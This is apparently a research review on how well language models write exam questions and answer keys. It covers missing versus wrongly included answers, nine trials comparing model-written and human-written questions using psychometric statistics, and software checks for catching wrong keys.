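To measure the difference, the researchers took 240 sets of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They added two wrong words to each set or removed two correct ones, then asked models to repair it. Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the added words but restored only 10% of the missing ones. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% and restored 15%. These two models, both from 2024, were therefore six to seven times as likely to catch a wrong word as to restore a missing one.

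Larger models restored more of the missing words, partly because they added more words overall. Qwen2.5-72B recovered 38% of the missing words but added an average of more than five words to each unaltered set. GPT-5.1 recovered 57% but added words to 84% of the unaltered sets. Some of those additions were probably good synonyms that WordNet lacks, so this test makes the models look somewhat worse than they are.

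GPT-5.1 also did the task with the 15-word lists, where the correct set is certain. It removed planted wrong words at a rate 30 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. For missing words, the difference was 9 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 114 lists. A review that mostly deletes entries will therefore tend to leave the key too short.

The school items seem to show the same pattern. The evaluator's comments on 2,586 failed fill-in items include 316 omissions and 33 over-inclusions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* uses the same 43,227 scored items as the CLAIM study, so the two are not independent evidence about real exam questions.

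The ratio of omissions to over-inclusions is also uncertain. When the evaluator rescored fill-in items that it had failed, it failed them again only 25% of the time. The small hand check of Grade 12 items found eight over-inclusions and two omissions in one round, then three over-inclusions and four omissions in a later one. The experiments with planted errors show that omissions are harder to find, but it is still unclear how much more common they are than over-inclusions in school items.

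### Replacing the list with a rule

Some keys can use a rule instead of a list of accepted answers. Qwen2.5-3B's F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.999 when it wrote a short program to accept the right words instead of listing them. A marking program can apply such a rule to any answer a student gives, including one that nobody predicted.

In mathematics, a key can often give a rule instead of listing every correct answer, but the rule needs careful wording. Suppose the algebra item from the first section, (3x + 2)(4), asked for a written answer. A key that lists only 12x + 8 would wrongly reject 8 + 12x. The rule "accept anything equal to 12x + 8" would accept both, but it would also give a mark to a student who copied out the question. The rule must also require the brackets to be multiplied out.

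The 0.999 also depended on the prompt stating the rule, so the model only had to translate it into code. Models did much worse in another of the paper's experiments, where they had to work out what counted as correct from a description of a programming task and then write tests to check solutions. The Qwen2.5 models' tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions, often because the tests required something the description never mentioned.

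For a vocabulary question, the teacher can instead limit the acceptable answers by asking for "a word from this week's list". CLAIM's rules include a check that every word in the key is on the list shown to students, because models had often included words that weren't. The drawback is that the question then tests whether students recognise a word more than whether they can produce one.

### Testing the key against known correct answers

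A key that rejects an answer already known to be correct must be wrong, so the researchers discarded any of the programming tests that rejected a reference solution. For the Qwen2.5 models, this reduced the share of correct solutions wrongly rejected from 58–81% to 1–5%. But only 20–39% of the tests remained.

How well the check works depends on the answers it uses. Nearly any key for Maya's sentence would accept "calm", so testing that answer reveals little, but testing "unruffled" would expose the omission. Colleagues who answer the item without seeing the key can supply less obvious answers. Other models can too, though their agreement is more often used to check multiple-choice keys.

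Students' answers are an even better source. *NH SAS Machine Scored Items*, a proposal by the American Institutes for Research for New Hampshire's state tests, describes using them to correct the rules by which computers mark written answers. After a trial of the items, staff sample answers from three groups of students in equal numbers. The first group did well on the whole test but badly on the item, so their answers are likely to reveal omissions. The second did badly on the test but well on the item, which makes over-inclusions more likely. The third performed as expected.

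Teachers read the answers and recommend which to accept or exclude, and the state education department approves the changes. Before rescoring the item, staff check every answer whose score has changed, in case the correction caused a new error. For some types of item, AIR also compares the computer's marks on 500 answers with marks given by hand. These checks require a trial with real students, which a teacher writing next week's test doesn't have.

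### Deciding unexpected answers case by case

Exam boards that use human markers don't expect the first version of a key to be complete. AQA calls its *Mark scheme* (2023) for a GCSE history paper, taken by English students at about 16, "a working document". Its examiners read a number of students' scripts before they agree how to mark, and they discuss and decide how to handle answers that the scheme doesn't cover. If a marker later finds an unusual answer, they must refer it to the lead assessment writer.

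Computer marking can include a similar step. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* notes that current systems often send unusual answers to a person. For fill-in items, the computer would accept any answer on the key and send the rest to a marker instead of scoring them zero. The student who wrote "unruffled" would then get credit. The one who wrote "quiet" would still get credit too, because the key wrongly accepts that answer and no marker would see it.

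A language model could do the second marking, but it can repeat the key's mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that model judges that mark against a reference list tend to give low scores to correct answers missing from it. Without a reference, they tend to accept too many wrong answers. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) reports that a model's marks can change with the wording of the prompt, the marking instructions and the order of the answers.

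A decision about whether to accept an answer has to apply to every student, whoever makes it. If a marker first accepts "unruffled" on the fortieth script, any earlier student who wrote it should get the mark too. A teacher with one class can recheck the earlier scripts, but a testing company that promises instant results may already have sent out the scores.

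## Do model-written questions measure students as well as human-written ones?

Researchers have to try a question on students to learn how well it measures them, because expert review can't show this. Nine trials published in 2025 and 2026 compared students' results on model-written and human-written questions. The model-written questions were usually easier. In most trials they separated strong students from weak ones about as well as the human-written questions did, but in two they did noticeably worse.

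### A field trial in American colleges

Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial, reported in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, to test whether a model could write a short exam for almost any college course from the instructor's own materials. They used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025.

For each course, o3-mini received the course description, the syllabus, past homework or exams, and five sample questions from a 2012 practice exam for AP Statistics, a standardized American high school course. It then wrote one four-option question with a key and an explanation. In a second request, o3-mini judged the question good or bad. A question failed if it repeated an earlier topic, went beyond the course materials or was about course logistics. One rejected question was about which mistake would get a biochemistry report returned ungraded.

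The program added up to five good and five bad questions to the next prompt as examples, and repeated the cycle until it had 20 good ones. It revised the prompt each time but never repaired a rejected question.

A final round of judging removed questions that didn't suit the course or whose answer key the judge disputed. The program then kept the ten questions the judge rated hardest, because the researchers had noticed that o3-mini tended to write easy ones. The paper describes no human check of the keys.

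The trial took place in spring 2025 and covered 91 classes with 1,686 students. All the students took the same test of quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester and a ten-question exam near the end. In 71 classes, with 1,208 students, o3-mini wrote the exam. The other 20 classes, with 478 students, were all in statistics, and their questions came from the same AP practice exam. It had 24 multiple-choice questions without figures or tables, and o3-mini picked ten for each class, favouring hard questions that fitted the course. Neither students nor instructors knew where the questions came from.

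### Separating hard questions from weak students

The two groups took different exams, so a low score could mean hard questions or weak students. Isley and colleagues separated the two with a two-parameter response model, which estimates the students' abilities and the properties of the items together. The probability that a student answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the student's ability, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, β, is the ability at which a student has an even chance of getting it right, so a high β means a hard item, unlike a high p. The item's discrimination, α, is how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. The shared test at the start of the semester puts both groups on the same scale.

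The average model-written item had a β of −0.45 and an α of 1.3, while the average AP item had a β of 0.35 and an α of 1.2. Putting these values into the formula gives the following chances of a correct answer.

| Student's ability (θ) | Average model-written item | Average AP item |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 33% | 17% |
| 0 (average) | 64% | 40% |
| 1 (strong) | 87% | 69% |

The model's items were clearly easier. Students got about 60% of them right, compared with 39% of the AP items, even though the program had kept only the model's items that it rated hardest. The best estimate of the difference in discrimination was 0.09 in the model's favour, but the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.25, so it is unclear which set discriminated better.

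The same formula shows how precisely a whole exam measures a student. Each item contributes α²P(1 − P) of information, which is greatest when the student has an even chance of answering correctly. If the items' information adds up to I, the exam's reliability for that student is I / (1 + I), the share of the variation in estimated ability that is real rather than measurement error. Peak information averaged 3.85 for the model-written exams, a reliability of 0.79, and 2.61 for the AP exams, a reliability of 0.72. The AP exams were more precise only for students well above average, from about θ = 0.75 upwards.

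### What the American trial can and can't support

Isley and colleagues conclude that the model's questions performed about as well as questions experts wrote for a standardized exam, the AP. But they did not assign classes to exams at random. Only statistics classes took the AP exam, while the model wrote exams for courses from chemistry to programming, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who wrote the questions from the effect of the subject.

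The human-written questions were also a weak benchmark. They all came from one AP practice exam for high-school students, whereas o3-mini had each instructor's own materials. An exam that fits the course should be easier and may measure better, whoever writes it, so an exam written by the instructor would have been a fairer comparison. The two sets of questions weren't fully independent either, since o3-mini had five of the AP questions as examples.

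The response model also assumes that each student has a single ability, which covers both quantitative reasoning in January and, say, biochemistry in May. The model-written group had only about 17 students per class, too few to measure an item well. The statistical method compensates by pulling each item's estimate towards the average, which probably helps explain why no model-written item had low discrimination while 8% of the AP items did.

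The method also allows only positive values of α, so this analysis couldn't have found the negative values that can point to a wrong answer key. An item that strong students got wrong more often than weak students would instead have shown a low positive α.

A narrower conclusion is safe. With no human editing, o3-mini wrote ten-question quizzes that ranked students reasonably well in a wide range of courses.

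### A national specialist exam in Switzerland

Instructors in the American trial could set the exam as homework. In *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) studied a much higher-stakes exam, the Swiss national examination in gynaecology and obstetrics. The 304 candidates were doctors in specialist training, 166 taking it as their basic exam and 138 as their final one. All answered the same 120 questions.

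The researchers wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and refined it until further changes stopped helping. Eight specialists wrote the human-written questions at a workshop. About 15 experts on the national review board then judged both sets without knowing which was which.

| Stage | GPT-4o items | New expert items |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | 90 | 25 |
| Sent to the review board | 45 | 23 |
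| Approved | 23 | 15 |
| Used in the exam | 12 | 14 |

The board approved 60% of the experts' drafts but only 26% of GPT-4o's. The gap in the last row is misleadingly large because the exam committee capped GPT-4o's share at 12 items and chose the best of those available.

Most of the difference arose before the board met. Screening removed half of GPT-4o's drafts, most often because a question required too little thought (27 drafts) or had structural flaws such as clues to the answer and implausible distractors (24). Factual errors, irrelevant content and unclear cases together accounted for 12, and duplicates for seven. Some drafts had more than one fault. The experts' questions had an advantage at this stage because small groups of colleagues revised them during the workshop. The board then approved 51% of GPT-4o's remaining questions and 65% of the experts'. With so few questions, that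 gap could easily be due to chance.

Candidates answered 84.7% of the GPT-4o items correctly, compared with 73.5% of the new expert items and 69.4% of the 89 older items from the exam's question bank. Discrimination, or how well an item separates stronger candidates from weaker ones, was similar across the three sets. Among the basic candidates, the average correlation between the score on an item and the score on the rest of the exam was 0.24 for GPT-4o's items, 0.19 for the new expert items and 0.23 for the bank items. Among the final-stage candidates, the figures were 0.15, 0.15 and 0.17.

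Weak distractors partly explain why the GPT-4o items were easier. In six of the 11 GPT-4o items with a single correct answer, no distractor attracted even 5% of the final-stage candidates. The same was true of two of the 11 comparable expert items and five of 56 from the bank. GPT-4o's items had more chances to include an effective distractor, because each had five options, while six of the 11 expert items had only four.

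The review may also have made GPT-4o's items easier. Anschuetz and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have been more likely to remove questions that looked complex or ambiguous. The team didn't record every revision, so it couldn't measure how much editing changed the difficulty or distractors.

Adding the GPT-4o items barely changed the exam's reliability. This is weak evidence in their favour, because 12 items out of 115 were too few to affect it much.

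### Seven smaller trials

Two trials used model-written questions with little editing. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026) used a one-sentence prompt to ask Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot then based on GPT-4, for 120 questions. An examiner chose 25 for accuracy and range of topics, and a paediatrician confirmed the answers. The only edits were to spelling, grammar and the order of the options. The 25 human questions came from a paediatrician and had no formal peer review, yet they performed better. Three of Copilot's questions had negative discrimination, meaning that weaker students did better on them than stronger students, while none of the paediatrician's did. Of Copilot's 100 wrong options, 47 were each chosen by fewer than 5% of students, compared with about a third of the paediatrician's.

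A neurophysiologist at the University of Bonn checked 20 GPT-4o questions for accuracy and found nothing to correct. Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* that students got 77% of them right, compared with 48% of a lecturer's questions on the same topics. The two sets were almost identical in discrimination, meaning how well they separated stronger students from weaker ones. In an earlier trial by the same group, ChatGPT 3.5's questions were similar in difficulty to the human-written ones but had weaker discrimination.

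Three other teams screened the questions more thoroughly. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, Cologne, 2026) paired 24 specialist-written questions on medical imaging with 24 from GPT-4o on the same topics. GPT-4o wrote two candidates per topic, and the team used the second if the first was poor. Their only edit was to delete one filler word. The two sets performed almost identically, and participants guessed which was which no better than chance.

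In *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, Ahmed, Kerr and O'Malley (2025) had GPT-4 write 220 questions for a Scottish medical course. Staff rejected 31%, made minor changes to 47% and left 22% unchanged. In practice exams, 50 of these questions and 50 human-written ones did not differ significantly on average. But 24 of the human-written questions had a discrimination index above 0.3, the level the school normally requires in exams that count, compared with only 12 of GPT-4's. Chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time.

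The only trial with young children tested reading comprehension in Portuguese primary schools. Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Classroom*, compared published human-written questions with questions from GPT-4o, from Google's open model Gemma-2, and from a two-step method in which a small model wrote the question and Gemma-2 wrote the options. Experts found no faults in 33 of 45 questions from each of the human writers, GPT-4o and Gemma-2, but in only 25 of 45 from the two-step method. Pupils saw only the questions that passed. The questions did not differ significantly in difficulty or discrimination, though the human distractors were more tempting. Every distractor attracted at least one pupil in 58% of the human questions and 45% of GPT-4o's.

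*Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* describes a regular course exam at a German medical school. A GPT model trained on the department's slides and past exams wrote half of the 30 questions, and faculty wrote the rest. Both sets did a poor job of separating stronger students from weaker ones, with average discrimination indexes of 0.08 for the model's questions and 0.09 for the faculty's. The faculty average excludes one question that the researchers dropped because its index was negative, but the model's average includes three questions with negative indexes. Including the dropped question would lower the faculty average to about 0.07.

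The newest model in these trials is ChatGPT-5.1, which Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested in *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, a study of doctors preparing for a family medicine exam in Singapore. They gave the model and the human writers the same sample question and writing guidance. Clinicians then edited the model's 30 questions for medical accuracy, local guidelines and plausible distractors. Doctors scored lower on the edited questions than on the human-written ones, averaging 19.1 out of 30 compared with 21.1.

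The extra difficulty didn't improve the measurement. Average discrimination was 0.09 for the model's questions and 0.18 for the human ones. Six of the model's questions and three of the human ones had negative discrimination. The highest-scoring doctors seemed to lose the most marks on the model's set. Sze and colleagues estimate that a test would need 116 questions like the model's, or 48 like the human ones, to reach a reliability of 0.70. The doctors still rated both sets as equally clear and relevant.

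The table lists the nine trials, with the model's result first in each pair. D is the difference between top and bottom scorers, and α is the slope in the response model. The other discrimination figures are correlations. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Trial | Model | Human changes to its items | Items | Test-takers and setting | Correct | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
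| US colleges | o3-mini | None described | 10 per class, 24 AP items in all | 1,208 and 478, homework or classwork | 60%, 39% | α 1.3, 1.2 |
| Swiss gynaecology | GPT-4o | Screened and revised | 12, 14 | 304, national exam | 85%, 74% | 0.24, 0.19 (basic candidates) |
| Paediatrics | Copilot | Spelling, grammar, option order | 25, 25 | 159, practice | 66%, under 60% | D 0.19, 0.29 |
| Bonn neurophysiology | GPT-4o | None after an accuracy check | 20, 20 | 145, practice | 77%, 48% | 0.29, 0.30 |
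| Cologne imaging | GPT-4o | Screened, one word cut | 24, 24 | 128, mock exam | 67%, 65% | 0.29, 0.27 |
| Scottish medicine | GPT-4 | Screened, minor edits | 50, 50 | 142, practice | 70%, 64% | D 0.24, 0.28 |
| Portuguese reading | GPT-4o, Gemma-2, two-step method | Screened, dialect corrected | 91, 33 | 284, classwork | 77–80%, 77% | D 0.34–0.41, 0.41 |
| Anaesthesiology | Fine-tuned GPT | Specialist review | 15, 14 | 157, course exam | 79%, 81% | D 0.08, 0.09 |
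| Singapore family medicine | ChatGPT-5.1 | Edited by clinicians | 30, 30 | 73, practice | 64%, 70% | 0.09, 0.18 |

### Why the trials disagree

The most important caveat to these results is that people selected the questions. Swiss candidates saw the best 12 of 90 drafts, and Portuguese pupils saw only questions that experts had approved. The trials therefore tested a model together with the people who filtered its output. A teacher who uses the first 12 questions a chatbot generates shouldn't expect the same results.

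Editing explains less of the difference between studies than one might expect. The unedited questions in Bonn separated strong students from weak ones as well as the lecturer's did, while the carefully edited questions in Singapore did not match the human-written ones. Editors can correct a factual error or a clumsy sentence, but they have to guess which wrong answers will tempt a weak student and which will mislead a strong one.

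The human-written questions also differed between studies. In Bonn, a single lecturer wrote them and students got fewer than half right, so the 29-point gap may be due as much to the lecturer's questions being hard as to the model's being easy. The Swiss questions came from a question bank and had already been through earlier exams and statistical checks, which no new question has.

Much of the remaining disagreement is probably chance, because six of the nine trials had 30 or fewer items from each source. Adding students doesn't solve this problem. In the Singapore results, the doctors' average scores on the two sets differed by two marks. This difference is highly significant when the doctors are treated as the sample (p < 0.001), which means that similar doctors would also find one of these sets of 30 questions harder than the other. Conclusions about ChatGPT-5.1's questions in general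 require treating the questions as the sample, and the difference in difficulty is then well within chance (p = 0.29).

The Swiss finding on difficulty has the same limitation. Its significance test treats the 304 candidates as the sample, so it can't show that another 12 questions from GPT-4o would also be easier. The Bonn test compared items, and the difference there was significant. The direction was also fairly consistent across trials, with students getting more of the model's questions right in seven of the nine.

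Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that the two sets of questions were equally difficult. With 24 questions on each side, the Cologne results are compatible with GPT-4o's questions being anywhere from about 10 percentage points harder to 15 points easier than the specialists'.

Combining trials should help, but the published review mostly covers an older model. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies found in a search up to November 2024, and ten of the 15 used ChatGPT 3.5. Across the three studies that compared the difficulty of ChatGPT 3.5's questions with that of human-written ones, the model's questions were 6 points easier, with an interval from 8 points harder to 20 points easier. No study in the review used students' answers to compare GPT-4 with human writers. Riehm and colleagues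 rate the certainty of all their evidence as very low.

### Easy questions and the pass mark

If a pass mark stays fixed while the questions get easier, weaker candidates pass. Under the response model from the American trial, if an exam consists entirely of average items and the pass mark is 50%, a student needs an ability of −0.45 to pass with the model-written items and 0.35 with the AP items. If ability is normally distributed, about 67% of students would pass the first exam and 36% the second.

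The Swiss exam used far fewer model-written questions. If every item carries one mark, replacing 12 new expert items with 12 from GPT-4o would raise the average score by about 1.3 marks out of 120, enough to change the result for candidates right at the pass mark. With 120 such items, the average would rise by about 13 marks.

An exam board can adjust the pass mark if it knows how hard the questions are, but this is hard to predict. In the Portuguese trial, experts' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to pupils' results. GPT-4o's own ratings were somewhat useful, as pupils answered wrongly 31% of the time on questions it rated harder and 13% of the time on those it rated easier. A lecturer who always sets the pass mark at 50% makes no such adjustment, and may credit better teaching when marks rise because the questions were easier.

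Moderately easy questions are useful in an exam that most people are meant to pass, because they best measure candidates of below-average ability, and that is where the exam needs to be precise. But a question that a borderline candidate has a 95% chance of getting right gives only about a fifth as much information about that candidate as one with an even chance. When no distractor attracts candidates, the question adds a mark to nearly everyone's score and does little to distinguish those who should pass from those who should fail.

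### Good averages can hide a wrong key

If 49 items in a 50-item exam each have a discrimination of 0.30, and the last has a wrong key and a discrimination of −0.20, the average is still 0.29. The averages in these trials therefore can't show that every key was right, and a candidate can lose a mark to a wrong key even when the exam's average is good.

A faulty question can still have good statistics. Isley and colleagues print a full programming languages exam in which one question asks which technique best reduces ambiguity in a grammar and simplifies parsing. The best option is left-factoring, which rewrites rules that begin in the same way. This simplifies some kinds of parsing but doesn't remove ambiguity. Students who know the subject can still find the intended answer because the other three options are worse. The question may therefore separate strong students from weak ones while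 teaching both groups that left-factoring reduces ambiguity.

Human-written questions can also be faulty despite good statistics. The Swiss exam began with 94 items from the question bank, all of which had passed expert review and analysis after earlier exams, but examiners later had to remove five for factual or formal faults.

### Fairness between groups

An item is unfair to a group if its members do worse on it than other people of the same ability. A lower average score isn't enough to show this, since the groups may differ in what they have learned. In the response model, an unfair item has a higher β for one group than for another. To check for this, testers need information about the test-takers and many answers from each group.

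These nine trials provide very little of either. The Cologne, Bonn and Singapore teams didn't collect data on age or sex. Anschuetz and colleagues did, but 80% of their candidates were women, and they compared the items by stage of training. The GPT-4o items were easier by about the same amount at both stages, so neither group gained a relative advantage. That doesn't show whether the items were equally fair to men and women, or to people working in a second language.

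Ahmed and colleagues cite reports of model-written exam questions with outdated terms, errors about age and gender, and content unsuited to the region. Linde and colleagues received no complaints about biased content from participants or experts, but a question can disadvantage a group even if no one finds it offensive.

Language is one likely cause. Leite and colleagues told their models to write in European Portuguese, but eight of Gemma-2's 45 questions were well formed only in Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers rewrote such questions before pupils saw them. Otherwise, children who grew up with Brazilian Portuguese might have found some of them easier than equally good readers who did not.

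## Can software catch a wrong key before the exam?

Software can prove that a key is right only when a rule determines the answer. A program can calculate a standard error, for example, but it can't derive the best treatment for a patient. When no rule determines the answer, the usual automatic check is another language model, whose answer is evidence rather than proof. The table lists five checks, starting with the one that can establish the most about a key.

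| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Subjects it suits | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed key | A formula and the item's numbers | The key and the options | Physics, statistics, arithmetic | A wrong formula, or a stem that doesn't fit it |
| Code or algebra system | The question, translated into code or equations | An answer, or pass or fail | Programming, algebra, calculus | A faulty translation |
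| Source match | The item and a passage | A sentence that supports the key, or none | Facts from textbooks, guidelines, laws | Errors in the source, and true distractors it doesn't mention |
| Blind solving | The stem and options, without the key | A second answer | Any subject that models answer well | Mistakes both models make |
| Self-review | The author model's own item and key | Approval or a correction | Slips in arithmetic or format | The author model's misconceptions |

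### Computing the key from the numbers

Here is a statistics item with two changing numbers, n and s.

> A random sample of n students took a mean of 40 minutes to finish a task, with a standard deviation of s minutes. What is the estimated standard error of the mean?

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's mean and the mean of the whole population. The usual estimate is s/√n, where s is the sample's standard deviation and n is its size. A program draws n from the square numbers 16 to 100 and s from the whole numbers 2 to 12, which allows 77 combinations. It computes the key and builds three distractors from common mistakes: s/n (no square root), s²/n (the variance of the mean) and s (no division). With n = 25 and s = 10, the key is 2 and the distractors are 0.4, 4 and 10.

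The program then compares the key with each distractor in all 77 combinations and finds seven with two correct options. When n = 36 and s = 6, for example, s/√n and s²/n both equal 1. The two expressions are equal whenever s = √n, so the designer excludes those cases and keeps the other 70.

The comparison has to use the numbers students will see. If the options showed whole numbers, n = 100 and s = 9 would also fail, because 0.9 and 0.81 both round to 1.

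None of this shows that s/√n is the right formula. A simulation can test that by drawing many samples of 25 from a population with a standard deviation of 10 and checking that their means have a standard deviation close to 2. But no calculation will show that the stem is wrong if the teacher only wants to know about these 25 students. In that case they are the whole population, and there is no sampling error to estimate.

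Some teaching platforms already work this way. STACK adds computer algebra to Moodle, a widely used online course system. *Development of Testing Methodology in Mathematics Education in the Context of Digitalization* (2025) describes a STACK exercise in which students match a function with its first and second derivatives. STACK draws the numbers at random and works out the derivatives itself. *A Psychometric and Practical Comparison of Standard Moodle-Based and STACK-Based Step-by-Step Tests* (2026) points out that the teacher still has to define the task's structure, write the rules for accepting answers and test possible solution paths.

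### Running code and solving equations

A programming question can come with code that tests its answer. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes Python exercises, each with a sample solution and a set of tests. Running the solution against the tests shows whether the two agree, but not whether either matches the question. If the question asks for words longer than five letters, and both the solution and the tests wrongly include five-letter words, the solution passes despite the error.

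For algebra, a program can check the key by substituting it into the equation. This would catch a key of x = 6 for 3x + 5 = 20. But a key of x = 3 passes the same test for x² = 9, even though it omits −3. *Grading the Graders* (2026) therefore separates checks that an answer is correct from checks that it is complete.

That study built a checker around SymPy, a free algebra library. The checker caught an answer that someone had changed from the correct range, 0 to 1, to −1 to 1. But over three runs, the full system solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 test problems, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. Accuracy depended largely on how the model broke problems into steps for SymPy. When an algebra check disagrees with a key, the error may therefore be in how the model translated the problem.

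### Lecture-to-Quiz checks the options, but not the key

Shintani (2026), in *Self-hosted Lecture-to-Quiz*, documents a full set of automatic checks. The pipeline turns lecture notes into five-option questions using Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024. Ordinary code then rejects a question if

- the format is wrong or it doesn't have exactly one option marked correct
- it nearly repeats another question
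- any other option is mathematically equal to the marked one.

The model can retry up to three times. If two distractors are equal, or if an answer is rounded without a rounding instruction, the code also issues a warning but does not reject the question.

Shintani ran the pipeline 15 times on short notes about entropy and collected 120 questions. All 120 passed, and the model needed only two retries. Eight questions drew warnings. Seven of the warnings were about rounding, and at least one of those was a false alarm. The other was about two distractors, log₂(0.25) and 2 log₂(0.5), which both equal −2.

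The perfect pass rate reveals little about the keys. One question asks for the entropy in bits of a coin that lands on one side with probability 0.9. The options are 0.1368, 0.3322, 0.469, 0.6 and 1, and the calculation is

−0.9 log₂(0.9) − 0.1 log₂(0.1) = 0.1368 + 0.3322 = 0.469

The marked answer, 0.469, is right. But if the model had marked 0.3322, which is only the second term of the sum, the question would still have passed, because it would have had five different numbers with one marked correct and the code never calculates the entropy.

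The test for equal options also has gaps. It treats numbers as equal only if they differ by less than a billionth, so 1/3 and 0.33 count as different. It compares algebraic expressions at five random values, so x and √(x²) look identical if all five are positive. Shintani recommends using the checks to direct experts' attention, not to replace the experts.

### Matching the key to a source

For a factual question, software can compare the key with the textbook page, guideline or law the key is based on. A model finds and quotes a sentence that supports the key, if there is one. Because a model can invent a quotation, a plain text search should then confirm that the sentence appears in the source.

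This catches many invented facts, but matching words is easier than matching meaning. If a textbook says that the European Union had 28 members until 2020, a check that only matches words could accept "28" as the key to a question about how many members there are now. The source may also be wrong or out of date. Few passages rule out every distractor, so a second correct option can go unnoticed if the passage doesn't mention it.

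*Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning* (Wang and Katsaggelos, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts an explanation as faulty if any of its claims is missing from a reference collection of facts. That rule also rejects true claims that the collection lacks.

Questions still need checking even when the model that writes them has the source material. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) describes a data science question that had no correct option, though the model that wrote it had the lecture materials. Shintani's pipeline attaches page numbers to each question, which helps a reviewer find the passage, but its code doesn't compare the key with that page. If the crucial information is in a figure, the text extraction may miss it and the model may guess.

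### Blind solving by a second model

In blind solving, a second model answers the question without seeing the key, and a program compares the two answers. It works in any subject, but its value depends on how the second model gets its answer.

The key has to stay hidden because models can accept a wrong answer that looks right. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models marked physics answers without a reference solution. On 13 questions, all five gave full marks to an answer from GPT-3.5 that the human marker had scored zero. The answers had sensible units and scientific notation, but the numbers were wrong, often by a factor of ten.

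The options can also reveal the key. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer 113 legal questions without the question text. The model chose the right option 38% of the time when it had written the wrong options itself and 27% of the time with the original human-written ones. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap could be chance, but the test is easy to repeat. If a checker can find the key without the question text, its agreement is weak evidence that the key is correct.

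Shuffling the options helps prevent agreement based on an answer's position. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 graduate-level science questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. That drop could be due to chance, but the model chose option D less often than expected, whatever D contained.

A checker that must choose one letter can't report that two options are correct or that none is. The prompt should allow both replies, although some models still choose an option when none is right. A checker can also score each option separately. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated how correct each option was from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept a question only if the keyed answer scored at least two points higher than every other option. With a competent scorer, this rule would reject the earlier geometry question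 in which two options described the same plane.

### Asking the author model to check itself

The easiest check is to ask the model that wrote an item whether the item is right. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems and judge solutions. They defined a judge's gain as the accuracy of the solutions it accepts minus the accuracy of all solutions. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own work, larger when it judged other models in its family, and largest when it judged models from other families.

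Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family. The gains from checking may be small partly because newer models already check their work as they solve, leaving fewer errors for a second check to find. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions. Mathematical and logical tasks gained most from checking.

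Self-review can also raise false alarms. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to rewrite multiple-choice questions so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to solve them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13 for GPT-5.2, with standard errors of about 0.15. A disagreement could mean that the model wrote a bad question or that it wrongly answered a good one.

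Choosing the model that agrees with itself most often doesn't solve the problem. Across the same ten models, the more self-consistent ones reproduced more of the clinical mistakes in a set that physicians had confirmed. But ten models is a small sample, and within a single model, consistency on a topic didn't predict mistakes on it.

Wang and Katsaggelos report much better results from repeated review. In their system, GPT-4.1-nano writes a question, detectors check it for errors, and the model revises it. They report that seven rounds reduced errors by more than 90%. But some of the detectors are language models, and the paper describes no human check of the finished questions, so part of the reduction may be errors that the detectors no longer caught.

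### What is agreement worth?

Suppose a share e of keys is wrong. The checker agrees with a right key with probability a and with a wrong key with probability f. It therefore accepts wrong keys in a share ef of all items, and right keys in a share (1 − e)a. The error rate among accepted items is

ef / (ef + (1 − e)a)

The most important quantity here is f, the chance that the checker repeats the author's mistake. As an illustration, let e be 5% and a be 95%, with four options per question. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the checker is wrong 5% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options, so f is 1.7%. The other column assumes that f is 40%.

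| Out of 10,000 items (illustrative) | Independent mistakes, f = 1.7% | Shared mistakes, f = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys before the check | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong keys accepted | 8 | 200 |
| Right keys accepted | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| Error rate among accepted items | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Items flagged | 967 | 775 |
| Wrong keys among flagged items | 492 | 300 |

The same checker, equally accurate on right keys, cuts the share of wrong keys among accepted items by a factor of about 50 in one case and little more than 2 in the other. It also flags fewer items in the second case, so a low rate of disagreement doesn't show that the check is working.

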